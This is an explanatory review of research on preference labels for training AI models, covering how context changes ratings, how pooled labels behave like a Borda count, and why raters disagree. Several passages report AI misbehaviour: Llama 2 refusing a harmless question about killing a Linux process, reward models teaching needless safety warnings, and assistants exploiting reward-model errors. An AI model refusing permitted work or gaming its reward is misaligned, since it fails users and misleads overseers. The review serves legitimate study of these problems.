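The table shows inter-rater agreement in each setting. The researchers calculated the percentage of raters who made the most popular choice in each comparison, then averaged these percentages.

| Models compared | Raters | No context | Rater only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 70.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| | AI judges | 68.0 | 78.3 | 74.5 |
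| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 66.0 | 71.3 | 74.7 |
| | AI judges | 64.0 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 71.3 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| | AI judges | 73.2 | 81.0 | 75.9 |

Agreement rose in every case. All six increases among the AI judges were statistically significant. The only significant increase among people was 8.7 points, for Claude and Llama when both the models and the raters had the context. The other five increases among people were between 2.7 and 5.3 points.

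The percentages also look more impressive than they are, because the measure doesn't correct for chance. Suppose three raters toss coins to choose between two answers. All three agree a quarter of the time, which scores 100 percent, and two agree the rest of the time, which scores 67 percent, so the average is 75 percent. If each rater calls a tie one time in ten and otherwise tosses a coin, the average is about 69 percent.

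So people without context agreed about as often as they would have by guessing. This fits the researchers' claim that judgements of underspecified requests can be arbitrary, but it may also be because the models were closely matched. Context lifted human agreement somewhat above that level, though not far. (The human and AI figures can't be compared directly, since five judges who tossed coins would score only about 69 percent.)

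Part of the increase may come from how the researchers asked for judgements. Raters with context had to check whether each answer met each stated requirement before giving an overall preference. The researchers instructed the AI judges to choose the answer that took more of the context into account. Raters can agree more easily on how many requirements an answer meets than on which answer is better. Human agreement was higher, between 77 and 83 percent, when one answer met more requirements than the other.

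Checklists can influence overall ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of annotators checked answers for specific errors before rating their overall quality, while another group only gave the overall rating. The first group's overall ratings followed the listed errors more closely. To separate the effect of the context from that of the checklist, Malaviya and colleagues would have needed a group of raters who saw the context but had no checklist.

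### Which model won

Context also changed which model raters preferred. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first and the second model in each pair. The rest were ties.

| Models compared | Raters | No context | Rater only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | AI judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
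| | AI judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | AI judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

When the models and the raters both had context, people reversed their preference in two of the three pairs, switching from Gemini to GPT-4o and from Jamba to Gemma. When only the raters had context, people's favourite stayed the same in all three pairs. These reversals therefore seem to depend on the models writing different answers, and some models used the context better than others.

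The AI judges' preferences did change when only the judges had the context. They switched from Gemini to GPT-4o and from Gemma to Jamba, and a tie between Claude and Llama became a clear lead for Llama. But the judges' instructions had also changed, from choosing the better answer to choosing the one that fitted the context, so it is hard to know how much of the shift was caused by the context itself.

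The number of human judgments is small. GPT-4o's record without context works out to 33 wins and 40 losses, a gap that could easily be chance. With context, it works out to 48 wins and 30 losses. The results are decent evidence that a ranking based on requests without context may not predict which model adapts better to a particular user. They are weaker evidence that context changes how people judge the same answers.

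### Fewer judgements based on style

The researchers also had GPT-4o sort raters' reasons into those about the surface of an answer, such as its clarity, tone, formatting and length, and those about its content, such as relevance, correctness and completeness. With context, the share of surface reasons fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Raters may fall back on style when they don't know what an answer is for, which would explain this shift. But some of the shift was likely whatever the raters thought, because the researchers counted "fits the context" as a reason about content, and raters can hardly give that reason when there is no context. The division between style and content is also awkward when the context specifies a length or format, because a rater who then complains that an answer is too long is talking about the user's needs.

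### Whose circumstances default answers suit

A model that receives an underspecified request has to assume something about the user. To find out what models assume, Malaviya and colleagues collected requests where a particular fact about the user, such as age, income or expertise, would matter. For each kind of fact, GPT-4o answered up to 1,000 requests without any information about the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to different users, for example to children, teenagers, young adults, middle-aged adults and seniors.

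The default answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than they suited experts. They also seemed to suit people from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults. The researchers describe this as a possible bias towards "WEIRD" users, a psychology acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

The researchers checked three of these patterns against human ratings of 75 requests. The correlation was 0.65 for age and 0.53 for culture, but only 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is the least certain. The researchers say the conclusion needs stronger agreement between people and the AI judge.

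Even when the researchers told GPT-4o who the user was, its answers still suited some users better than others. The differences were especially large for length, level of detail, gender and age.

### Later studies with newer models

Researchers have since tested the effect of context on newer models, mainly with AI judges. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) compared models on programming problems, keeping the requests identical and changing only the description of the user given to the judges. When the user was a beginner, the judges preferred GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to the company's more capable GPT-5.1 on 97 percent of the problems. When the user was an advanced developer, they preferred GPT-5.1 on 91 percent.

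The researchers read the answers and found a likely reason. GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. When the researchers rewrote the requests to suit the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 77 percent of the time, presumably because the requests now made it clear that the user wanted an explanation. When they reworded the requests without adding anything about the user, GPT-5.1 still won 6 percent of the time.

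Itzhak and colleagues also had six graduate students judge a small sample. The students agreed with the AI judges 89 percent of the time on requests in their original wording, though the researchers had picked fairly short comparisons on which at least two judges agreed. The human check was inconclusive on the rewritten requests. The difference between the beginner and the developer is therefore better supported than the reversal after rewriting.

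Ratings of health and financial advice can miss risks when the rater knows nothing about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate the safety of advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point scale. Professionals in healthcare and finance had invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, for instance someone with a chronic illness, large debts and little support. Without information about the client, the judge rated the advice about 5 (safe). It rated the same advice about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable clients and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability.

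Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the client to the request. They separately tested the facts users said they would be most likely to mention and those professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. Neither set fully closed the gap, so a judge may need to know more about the user than even a fairly forthcoming request reveals. The researchers did not formally validate the judge's scores against human ratings, and an AI judge may mark advice down simply because it has read that someone is vulnerable.

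More context doesn't always improve judgements. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports tests in which AI judges decided whether requests and answers were safe, with and without information explaining the request. The information consistently helped on one dataset and made no significant difference on another. Irrelevant information had almost no effect on most of the judges, which suggests that where context helped, it wasn't just because it added more text.

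## What pooling labels from different uses does to training

A developer usually trains one reward model on labels from many raters, who may have imagined different uses. The labels don't show whether a rater was thinking of a patient or a physician, but the reward model still gives each answer a single score.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. In their notation, u(a, z) is the value of answer a when the hidden context is z, which could be the purpose a rater had in mind. The rater picks answer a over answer b if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), and picks at random if the two are equal. Across all raters, the labels reveal only this:

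P(a, b) = the chance that a rater with a randomly drawn z picks a over b

The reward model learns from P(a, b) without ever seeing z, so training has to combine the different purposes somehow.

The letter z can also stand for a rater's identity, the instructions they were following or a lapse of attention. The definition therefore covers both mistakes and differences in purpose, which a developer would want to treat very differently.

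### One question, two kinds of rater

Suppose many people ask the same question, and the assistant can give a short answer or a long one. Most raters want the short one but wouldn't much mind the long one. The rest need detail and get nothing from the short answer.

| Raters | Share | Value of short answer | Value of long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want a quick answer | 60% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Need detail | 40% | 0 | 1.0 |
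| Average | | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Every rater picks the answer that is better for them, so the short answer wins 60 percent of the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model fits these labels best when it scores the short answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the long answer has a much higher average value. If the developer knew which kind of person was asking, the assistant could give everyone the answer they wanted, and the average value would be 1.0. These averages assume that one person's gain can be compared with another's, and Lambert and colleagues point out that economists disagree about whether preferences can be added up at all.

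The labels don't record how strong each preference is. In a second population, 60 percent of raters might value the short answer at 1.0 and the long one at 0, while 40 percent value them at 0.9 and 1.0. This population would produce the same labels as the first, but the short answer would be worth 0.96 on average and the long one 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank answers by their average value.

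Reinforcement learning can then magnify the majority's lead. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a formula for the ideal result of this step:

new share of an answer ∝ old share × exp(β × score)

A larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the assistant's starting point. If the assistant begins by giving the two answers equally often, it ends up giving the short one 60 percent of the time when β is 1, 88 percent when β is 5 and 98 percent when β is 10. According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), with no penalty the assistant would give only the top-scoring answer, so its answers could not reflect disagreement among raters.

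If the people who need detail grew from 40 to 60 percent of users, the long answer would win 60 percent of new labels, but a reward model trained on the old labels would still score the short answer higher. The old labels would be misleading even though nobody had changed their mind. Such shifts do happen; for example, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work has been growing. Developers can collect new labels when use changes. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) cites John Schulman's account of how OpenAI retrained reward models on user data to correct habits such as evasiveness and wordiness.

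### The Borda count

With two answers, pooling the labels amounts to a majority vote. With more answers, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it follows the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers:

BC(a) = the average of P(a, b) over all the answers b

The theorem states that the reward model gives answer a a higher score than answer b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b).

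Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that training ranks answers by their actual win rates. Training changes each answer's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so an answer with a higher score must also have a higher actual win rate. The underlying equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

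Adding a third answer to the example shows how this differs from a majority vote. This combined answer gives the quick answer first and the details below. The 60 percent who want a quick answer rank the short answer first, then the combined one, then the long one. The 40 percent who need detail rank the combined answer first because it is easier to navigate, then the long one, then the short one.

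| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against combined | Wins against long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Combined | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The combined answer gets the highest score, even though most raters prefer the short answer to the combined one. This seems sensible, since everyone finds the combined answer acceptable. Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count tends to favour such compromises over answers that divide people.

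But a compromise can also be worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers. Sixty percent of people value the first at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Ninety percent value the second at 3, and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values the third at 2. The first answer has the highest average value, 6 compared with 2.8 for the second, and most people prefer it to either alternative, but the second has the higher Borda count.

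The scores also depend on which answers the developer included. Without the long answer, the short one beats the combined one by 60 to 40. Adding the long answer, which nobody puts first, moves the combined one ahead of the short one. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem with near-duplicates. A language model may write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and the number of versions in the dataset can change the scores of all the answers.

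Raters can even get a result they prefer by lying. If those who want a quick answer falsely said they preferred the long answer to the combined one, the combined answer's average would drop to 40 percent and the short one would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such manipulation among the failures to expect from this kind of pooling, along with dissatisfied majorities and minority preferences that disappear. These are predictions from voting theory. Customers who want a product to change might have reason to manipulate its model, though paid annotators may have little.

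### How closely real training follows the theory

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that labels are unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give each answer whatever score fits best. The second assumption is not essential, because Halpern and colleagues prove the same result for other ways of sampling answers, as long as the Borda count gives more weight to comparisons with answers that are sampled more often.

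Real reward models are further from the other two assumptions. They learn from a limited number of labels and have to score answers that nobody has compared. Changing a reward model to fit one comparison also changes its scores for other answers. Halpern and colleagues report that a simplified reward model, which adds up fixed features of the text, can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every rater agreed about them, because it is fitting the rest of the data.

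Some developers also collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then follows another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the two-answer example, the data would no longer include the preferences of the 40 percent who need detail. Switching to direct preference optimisation wouldn't recover those preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this method has the same problem, because it removes the separate reward model without deciding whose preferences should count.

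Pooling can work better when raters are inconsistent. In the Bradley–Terry model, people choose less reliably when they hardly care which answer they get. Suppose the raters who want a quick answer choose the short one only 70 percent of the time, while those who need detail always choose the long one. The short answer then wins 42 percent of the labels, and the reward model correctly favours the long one. Pooling failed in the original example because raters always chose the answer they preferred, even when the difference was only 0.1.

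*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much value pooling can lose using distortion, which is the best average value an assistant could achieve divided by the average value it does achieve. An assistant that always gives the short answer has a distortion of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6. Halpern and colleagues report that distortion for the worst possible population increases with η, a measure of how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. When η is large, the worst-case distortion for ordinary reward learning is at least about η. It is about η/2 for Nash learning from human feedback, which trains an assistant to do well in comparisons against any other assistant. No method that has only one anonymous comparison from each rater does better in the worst case.

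Researchers have also looked for better ways to combine labels. *Differential Voting* (2026) studies training losses based on different voting rules. But when there are only two answers, any rule that follows the majority picks the short one, and so does Nash learning. Changing the rule would therefore not help the people who need detail. To help them, the developer would have to find out how strongly raters feel or what they want the answer for.

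### An experiment with two instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset to test the effect of hidden context. For half of the comparisons, Anthropic asked raters which answer was more helpful and honest. For the other half, it asked which was more harmful, and the answer they did not choose counts as the preferred one. A reward model trained on both halves gets no input showing which question the rater was answering.

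The researchers trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta. They then used 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to trick an assistant into doing something harmful. In each pair, one answer was safe and the other harmful.

| Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
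| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled reward model predicted helpfulness labels nearly as well as the one trained only on helpfulness. But it preferred the harmful answer in a quarter of the pairs, which the harmlessness model rarely did.

In the original dataset, most requests in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while most in the other half were innocent, so a reward model could infer from the request which standard to apply. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The results therefore show what can happen when the context is truly hidden, and may overstate the effect in ordinary data. The relabelling also added noise, since GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63 percent of the time when using the same standard.

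The paper's remedy is to have the reward model estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. The visible text explained 89 percent of the variation in value for a model trained on helpfulness labels and 77 percent for one trained on harmlessness labels, but only 53 percent for one trained on both. Judging answers by the low end of their range cut the share of harmful answers preferred from 25.1 to 13.4 percent in the best version, which had a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2 percent. But a wide range doesn't show whether raters had different purposes or made mistakes.

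### Disagreement without mistakes

Two randomly chosen raters from the first example agree only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than if they had tossed coins, even though none of the raters has made a mistake.

Raters who all want a quick answer but carelessly pick the wrong one 40 percent of the time would also agree 52 percent of the time, and the short answer would also win 60 percent of their labels. A majority vote among many of these careless raters would cancel out their errors, but the same vote among the original raters would throw away the correct labels of everyone who needs detail.

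Early work on language models reported agreement rates that fit either explanation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63 percent of the time. If people split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, one would expect that rate either if they share a purpose and choose wrongly about a quarter of the time, or if they never choose wrongly but a quarter of them have a different purpose. The agreement rates in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* are ambiguous in the same way.

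Agreement between reward models and people, which ranges from 60 to 75 percent, is even harder to interpret because it also reflects the reward models' own errors. Lambert and colleagues warn that such low accuracy may hide differences in context between users.

People with the same purpose can also disagree because two answers are about equally good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that OpenAI researchers and hired labellers picked the same text out of four 38 percent of the time on a sentiment task and 46 percent of the time on summarisation. Guessing would give 25 percent agreement on either task. The paper also notes significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent, especially when the texts were alike.

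Agreement varies with the question, which suggests that carelessness is not the whole explanation. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.65 percent of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. Some had probably been weighing the two qualities differently, though narrower questions may also be easier. In *RMB* (2024), agreement was 70 percent for helpfulness and 86 percent for harmlessness. In *HREF* (2024), the same 16 annotators judged answers to 11 categories of request, and their agreement ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across categories.

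Labellers also appear to make ordinary mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice among three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If the researchers were always right and every labeller had the same independent chance of error on every pair, agreement would have risen to about 81 percent. The smaller gain suggests that labellers tended to make mistakes on the same pairs, or that the researchers' own choices were noisy. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help.

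A developer could separate the two explanations by asking raters to judge the same pair again. The careless raters above would repeat their own choice only 52 percent of the time, while those with different purposes always would (assuming they have settled preferences, which the next section questions). The developer could also look at one rater's choices across many requests, because someone who needs detail will keep choosing long answers, while random slips have no pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotator disagreement, also distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. But both checks require a record of who gave each label, which pooled datasets often omit.

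### Unequal stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that helps American students apply to university. The developer asks customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Most customers come from wealthier families and prefer other information. The assistant learns to mention the grant less often, which is slightly more convenient for most students but leaves some poorer ones without information they need to afford university.

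The Borda count causes this because it replaces the value of an answer with its rank. A person's favourite answer gets the same credit whether they slightly prefer it or urgently need it. This isn't always bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a rule that counts intensity would also reward people for exaggerating.

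Stakes also differ between requests. Lambert and colleagues ask how developers should weigh different situations in a dataset, such as healthcare instructions and food choices. The standard loss gives every label the same weight, so a rater who notices a missing warning in an answer about chest pain has no more influence than one who prefers a recipe with less garlic.

A reward model trained on pooled labels has limited data and can't fit every request perfectly, so it may become better at one kind of request at the expense of another. If 95 percent of the labels were about food and 5 percent were about health, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy on food would offset a loss of 19 points on health in the overall figure. Developers can avoid this by giving some labels more weight or reporting accuracy separately for each kind of request, but first they have to decide which mistakes matter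 most.

### What the reward model learns and what users need

Lambert and Calandra call the wider problem objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to predict labels, train the assistant to get high scores from the reward model, and then evaluate the assistant with benchmarks or new ratings. They tend to assume that success at one stage will carry over to the next, but training doesn't guarantee this. The reward model also learns from a fixed set of labels that may not represent the people who later use the assistant.

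In the 60/40 example, a reward model that always scores the short answer higher correctly predicts 60 percent of new labels. No reward model could do better without information about the rater's purpose. (A later section covers providing this information as one remedy.) A reward model that always scores the long answer higher would correctly predict only 40 percent, yet an assistant trained on it would be worth 0.94 to the average user instead of 0.60. Low accuracy may therefore mean that the labels come from different uses, and higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a better assistant.

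Lambert and Calandra give the example of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process?" The question is about stopping a computer program, but the model treated it as a request to harm a living creature. They also describe reward models that overrate unhelpful phrases, such as safety warnings, which the assistant then learns to produce.

Hidden context is only one possible cause of these failures. An assistant can learn to exploit errors in a reward model even when all the labels came from people with the same purpose.

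### Why pooled labels still produced useful assistants

The success of ChatGPT and other assistants trained on pooled labels may seem to contradict all this. Lambert and Calandra concede that the success of such products shows the existing objective to be "effective enough to be worth studying and investing heavily in".

Theory helps to explain this success. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, a reward model trained on everyone's labels correctly ranks pairs that people rank the same way in every context. Many comparisons are probably like this, since nearly everyone prefers an answer that addresses the question to one that ignores it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling ranks answers by their average value if hidden context affects all the answers in the same random way. The 60/40 example doesn't meet this condition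 because the short answer's value varies much more between raters than the long one's.

Context is also often easier to see than in the example. A reward model can sometimes infer the right standard from the request, as the original Anthropic dataset showed. If users who want a detailed answer ask for one, the reward model no longer has to give both groups the same score. The damage should be greatest when people with different needs send requests that look the same.

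So the success of these assistants is good evidence that pooled labels contain a lot of useful information, and that differences in purpose don't ruin most of them. But it doesn't show how much better an assistant might be if its developer had recorded what each answer was for. People may also use an assistant because of what it learned before anyone rated its answers. And an assistant can be popular overall while serving a minority poorly. In the example, one that always gave the short answer would completely satisfy 60 percent of people. If the others stopped using it, they would also stop rating its answers, and the next round of user feedback would contain even fewer votes for detail.

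## When raters have no settled preference to report

Raters who judge the same pair of answers twice may contradict themselves because they had no preference until someone asked for one, not because they were careless. Telling them what the answers are for may not give them a preference.

### Absent preferences, constructed preferences and different readings

Survey researchers use the term non-attitude for an answer from someone with no real opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were close to random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that something similar happens when people judge AI output. Suppose a user types "Hello" and an annotator has to choose between two polite greetings. The annotator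 will pick one but probably doesn't care which, and knowing more about the user wouldn't give them a reason to prefer either.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, a user asks whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the assistant replies that judging someone's character requires looking at their actions over time. The same rater may find this reply balanced when thinking about fairness, but evasive when thinking about whether it answers the question. Psychologists have found that people sometimes choose one option but give a higher score to the one they rejected, so the same person could give contradictory feedback in comparisons and star ratings.

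Raters can also have firm preferences but understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Even annotators who know that a patient will read the migraine summary may disagree about whether a helpful summary should give her more figures or more reassurance.

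### Why general assistants raise more of these questions

People who rate a general assistant are more likely to face a question they have never considered, because they may have to judge a recipe, a reply to a grieving widow and an essay on immigration within an hour. People who rate only news summaries answer much the same question each time, and the developer can teach them a standard.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about judgements of political neutrality, emotional support and other abstract or value-laden qualities, which resemble the survey questions where researchers have found non-attitudes. This part of their argument relies on research outside AI, and they did not compare people rating a specialised system with people rating a general one.

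### The PRISM dataset

Much of the evidence on this problem comes from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples that roughly matched the British and American populations. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

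Participants first described how they thought an AI should behave and rated the importance of qualities such as creativity and safety. Most then had six conversations with AI models. Two conversations could be about anything, two had to be about something related to the participant's values, and two had to be about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. Participants weren't told what a good answer was, and rated every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider's position was recorded as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see.

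On average, participants rated the importance of factual, well-written and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100, and they mostly agreed. They were much more divided on whether an AI should reflect their own values, which they rated at 54 on average.

Unlike most annotators, the participants were rating answers to their own messages. They knew as much as anyone could about why they had sent them, so their ratings cannot have varied because they were guessing at a stranger's needs.

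### Checking whether people repeat their judgements

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks of whether a rater has a stable preference:

1. Show the rater the same item at another time. A large change suggests a non-attitude.
2. Reword the item without changing its meaning. A large change suggests a constructed preference.
3. Swap the order of two answers. If the choice changes, the rater may be taking shortcuts.
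4. Compare the rater's judgements of different items that involve the same value, to see whether they fit together.

For choices between two answers, the first check measures how often a rater chooses the same answer when a pair is repeated. A rate near 50 percent suggests guessing. For scores out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues treat two ratings as consistent if they are less than about 15 points apart. None of these checks can find a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that rater will be consistent. To find such raters, a developer would have to interview them or compare patterns of answers between groups.

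The researchers applied the first check to PRISM and found 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had rated. In 136 of these pairs (20 percent), the scores were at least 15 points apart. But in 71 of the 136, the messages or replies were not identical, so people may have had good reasons for scoring them differently. The researchers excluded these 71 pairs and any whose replies came from different models, then sorted the remaining 44 into four categories.

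| Category | One person's scores for an identical exchange | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hello", answered with a greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about Kanye West as a role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A model repeats the user's message word for word: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
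| Genuine but unsettled preference | A model agrees with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use in training |

These cases show that people sometimes contradict themselves, but not how often, because the researchers included only contradictions. The categories are also partly a matter of opinion, since the researchers called something a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine a reasonable preference about it. But a participant who scored the greeting 10 may have seen a friendlier one beside it that day. The slider also showed no number, so people would have found it hard to repeat a score even if they had wanted to.

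Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, or 31 per participant. Since most people had only six conversations, the pool probably includes different models' answers to the same message, which people can reasonably score differently.

For the second check, the researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. A person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

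One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and raters could reasonably disagree with those decisions. In one pair, both requests are about how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one includes "without exploiting them". The researchers treated a similar phrase as a real difference in a request about self-injury.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

In the paper's best-known result, removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases, and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. If that result holds, a developer's choice of which annotators to remove could change what an assistant learns to refuse.

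The researchers measured inconsistency differently here, because PluriHarms contains no repeated items. They had three AI models sort the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated this ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of their ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general. Most people's average ratio was below 1, which suggests that their judgements had some structure.

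The researchers then split the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. On average, the more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful than the other half did. If both halves rated the same number of requests, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

To test the effect on majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and recorded whether most of them rated a request above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how they got 18.6 percent from these counts. All 28 changes would be about that share of 150 requests, but the 17 that came from removing the less consistent annotators would be only 11 percent. The 11 that came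 from removing the more consistent annotators also suggest that some verdicts were close enough to change whenever half the annotators were missing.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean someone lacks a preference. A person who thinks some requests about privacy are harmless and others are terrible will have more varied ratings than someone who condemns them all. The measure may therefore partly identify people who judge case by case, which could explain why the less consistent half was more lenient.

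### What people mean by "helpful" and "truthful"

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) borrow the term "empty signifier" from political theory for a word that nearly everyone supports but nobody has clearly defined. Such words win agreement because each group can supply its own meaning. Their main example is "alignment", but they add that "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" become harder to define as more people use language models. They think it is easier to specify what a model should do when it has a narrower use, such as summarising fiction.

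A developer can respond by defining the words, training annotators to apply the definitions, and treating disagreement as error. Or it can let annotators use their own definitions and treat disagreement as information about how people differ. It makes a mistake if it collects labels the second way but pools them as if it had used the first. Agreement can be low even when the words are defined, as it was when researchers at the Chinese company Baidu gave annotators precise definitions of qualities such as coherence and safety.

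Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, examined what PRISM's 1,500 participants had written when asked how an AI should behave whatever the task. One researcher coded the answers for about 50 values, recording whether each person wanted or opposed them. Truthfulness was the most popular, wanted by 49 percent. A combined category of helpfulness, friendship and love followed at 23 percent, then usefulness and politeness at 22 percent each.

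The answers averaged only 40 words, so people mentioned whatever came to mind first and may have left out qualities they took for granted. These percentages therefore don't mean that half the participants didn't care about the truth.

Most people who wanted truthfulness used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more had different ideas of what it required. Some wanted the AI to present all sides so that they could decide for themselves, while others wanted it to rely on expert consensus or reputable sources. A smaller group mentioned peer review or fact-checking, and some wanted knowledge that was unpopular or politically incorrect. If these people were asked which of two answers about a disputed medical treatment was more truthful, they could choose different ones.

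*PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up to PRISM, also has separate categories for wishes that might all seem to be about truth, namely not lying, getting facts right, admitting uncertainty and presenting several viewpoints. An assistant could do well on one and badly on another, for instance by sincerely repeating a mistake.

On other matters, participants stated opposite preferences, which better definitions would not reconcile. Of the 15 percent who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 percent were in favour and 33 percent were against. Of the 11 percent who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent rejected them, sometimes as censorship.

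Stating what the AI will be used for might settle some of these preferences. One participant wrote that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked", and others wanted different behaviour in professional conversations and storytelling. But the question had specifically invited people to mention such differences, so the answers don't show how often people would think of them unprompted.

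The researchers also disagreed about what words meant. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, agreement was only 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale attribute this to consistent differences in how the two coders understood categories such as helpfulness and customisation.

### Whether unsettled preferences are still useful

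People may answer inconsistently because a question is hard. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the choices within and across sessions, shuffling the order of the patients and the facts about them. They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. People who took longer to answer also tended to be less consistent, whereas one would expect the opposite if rushing were the cause.

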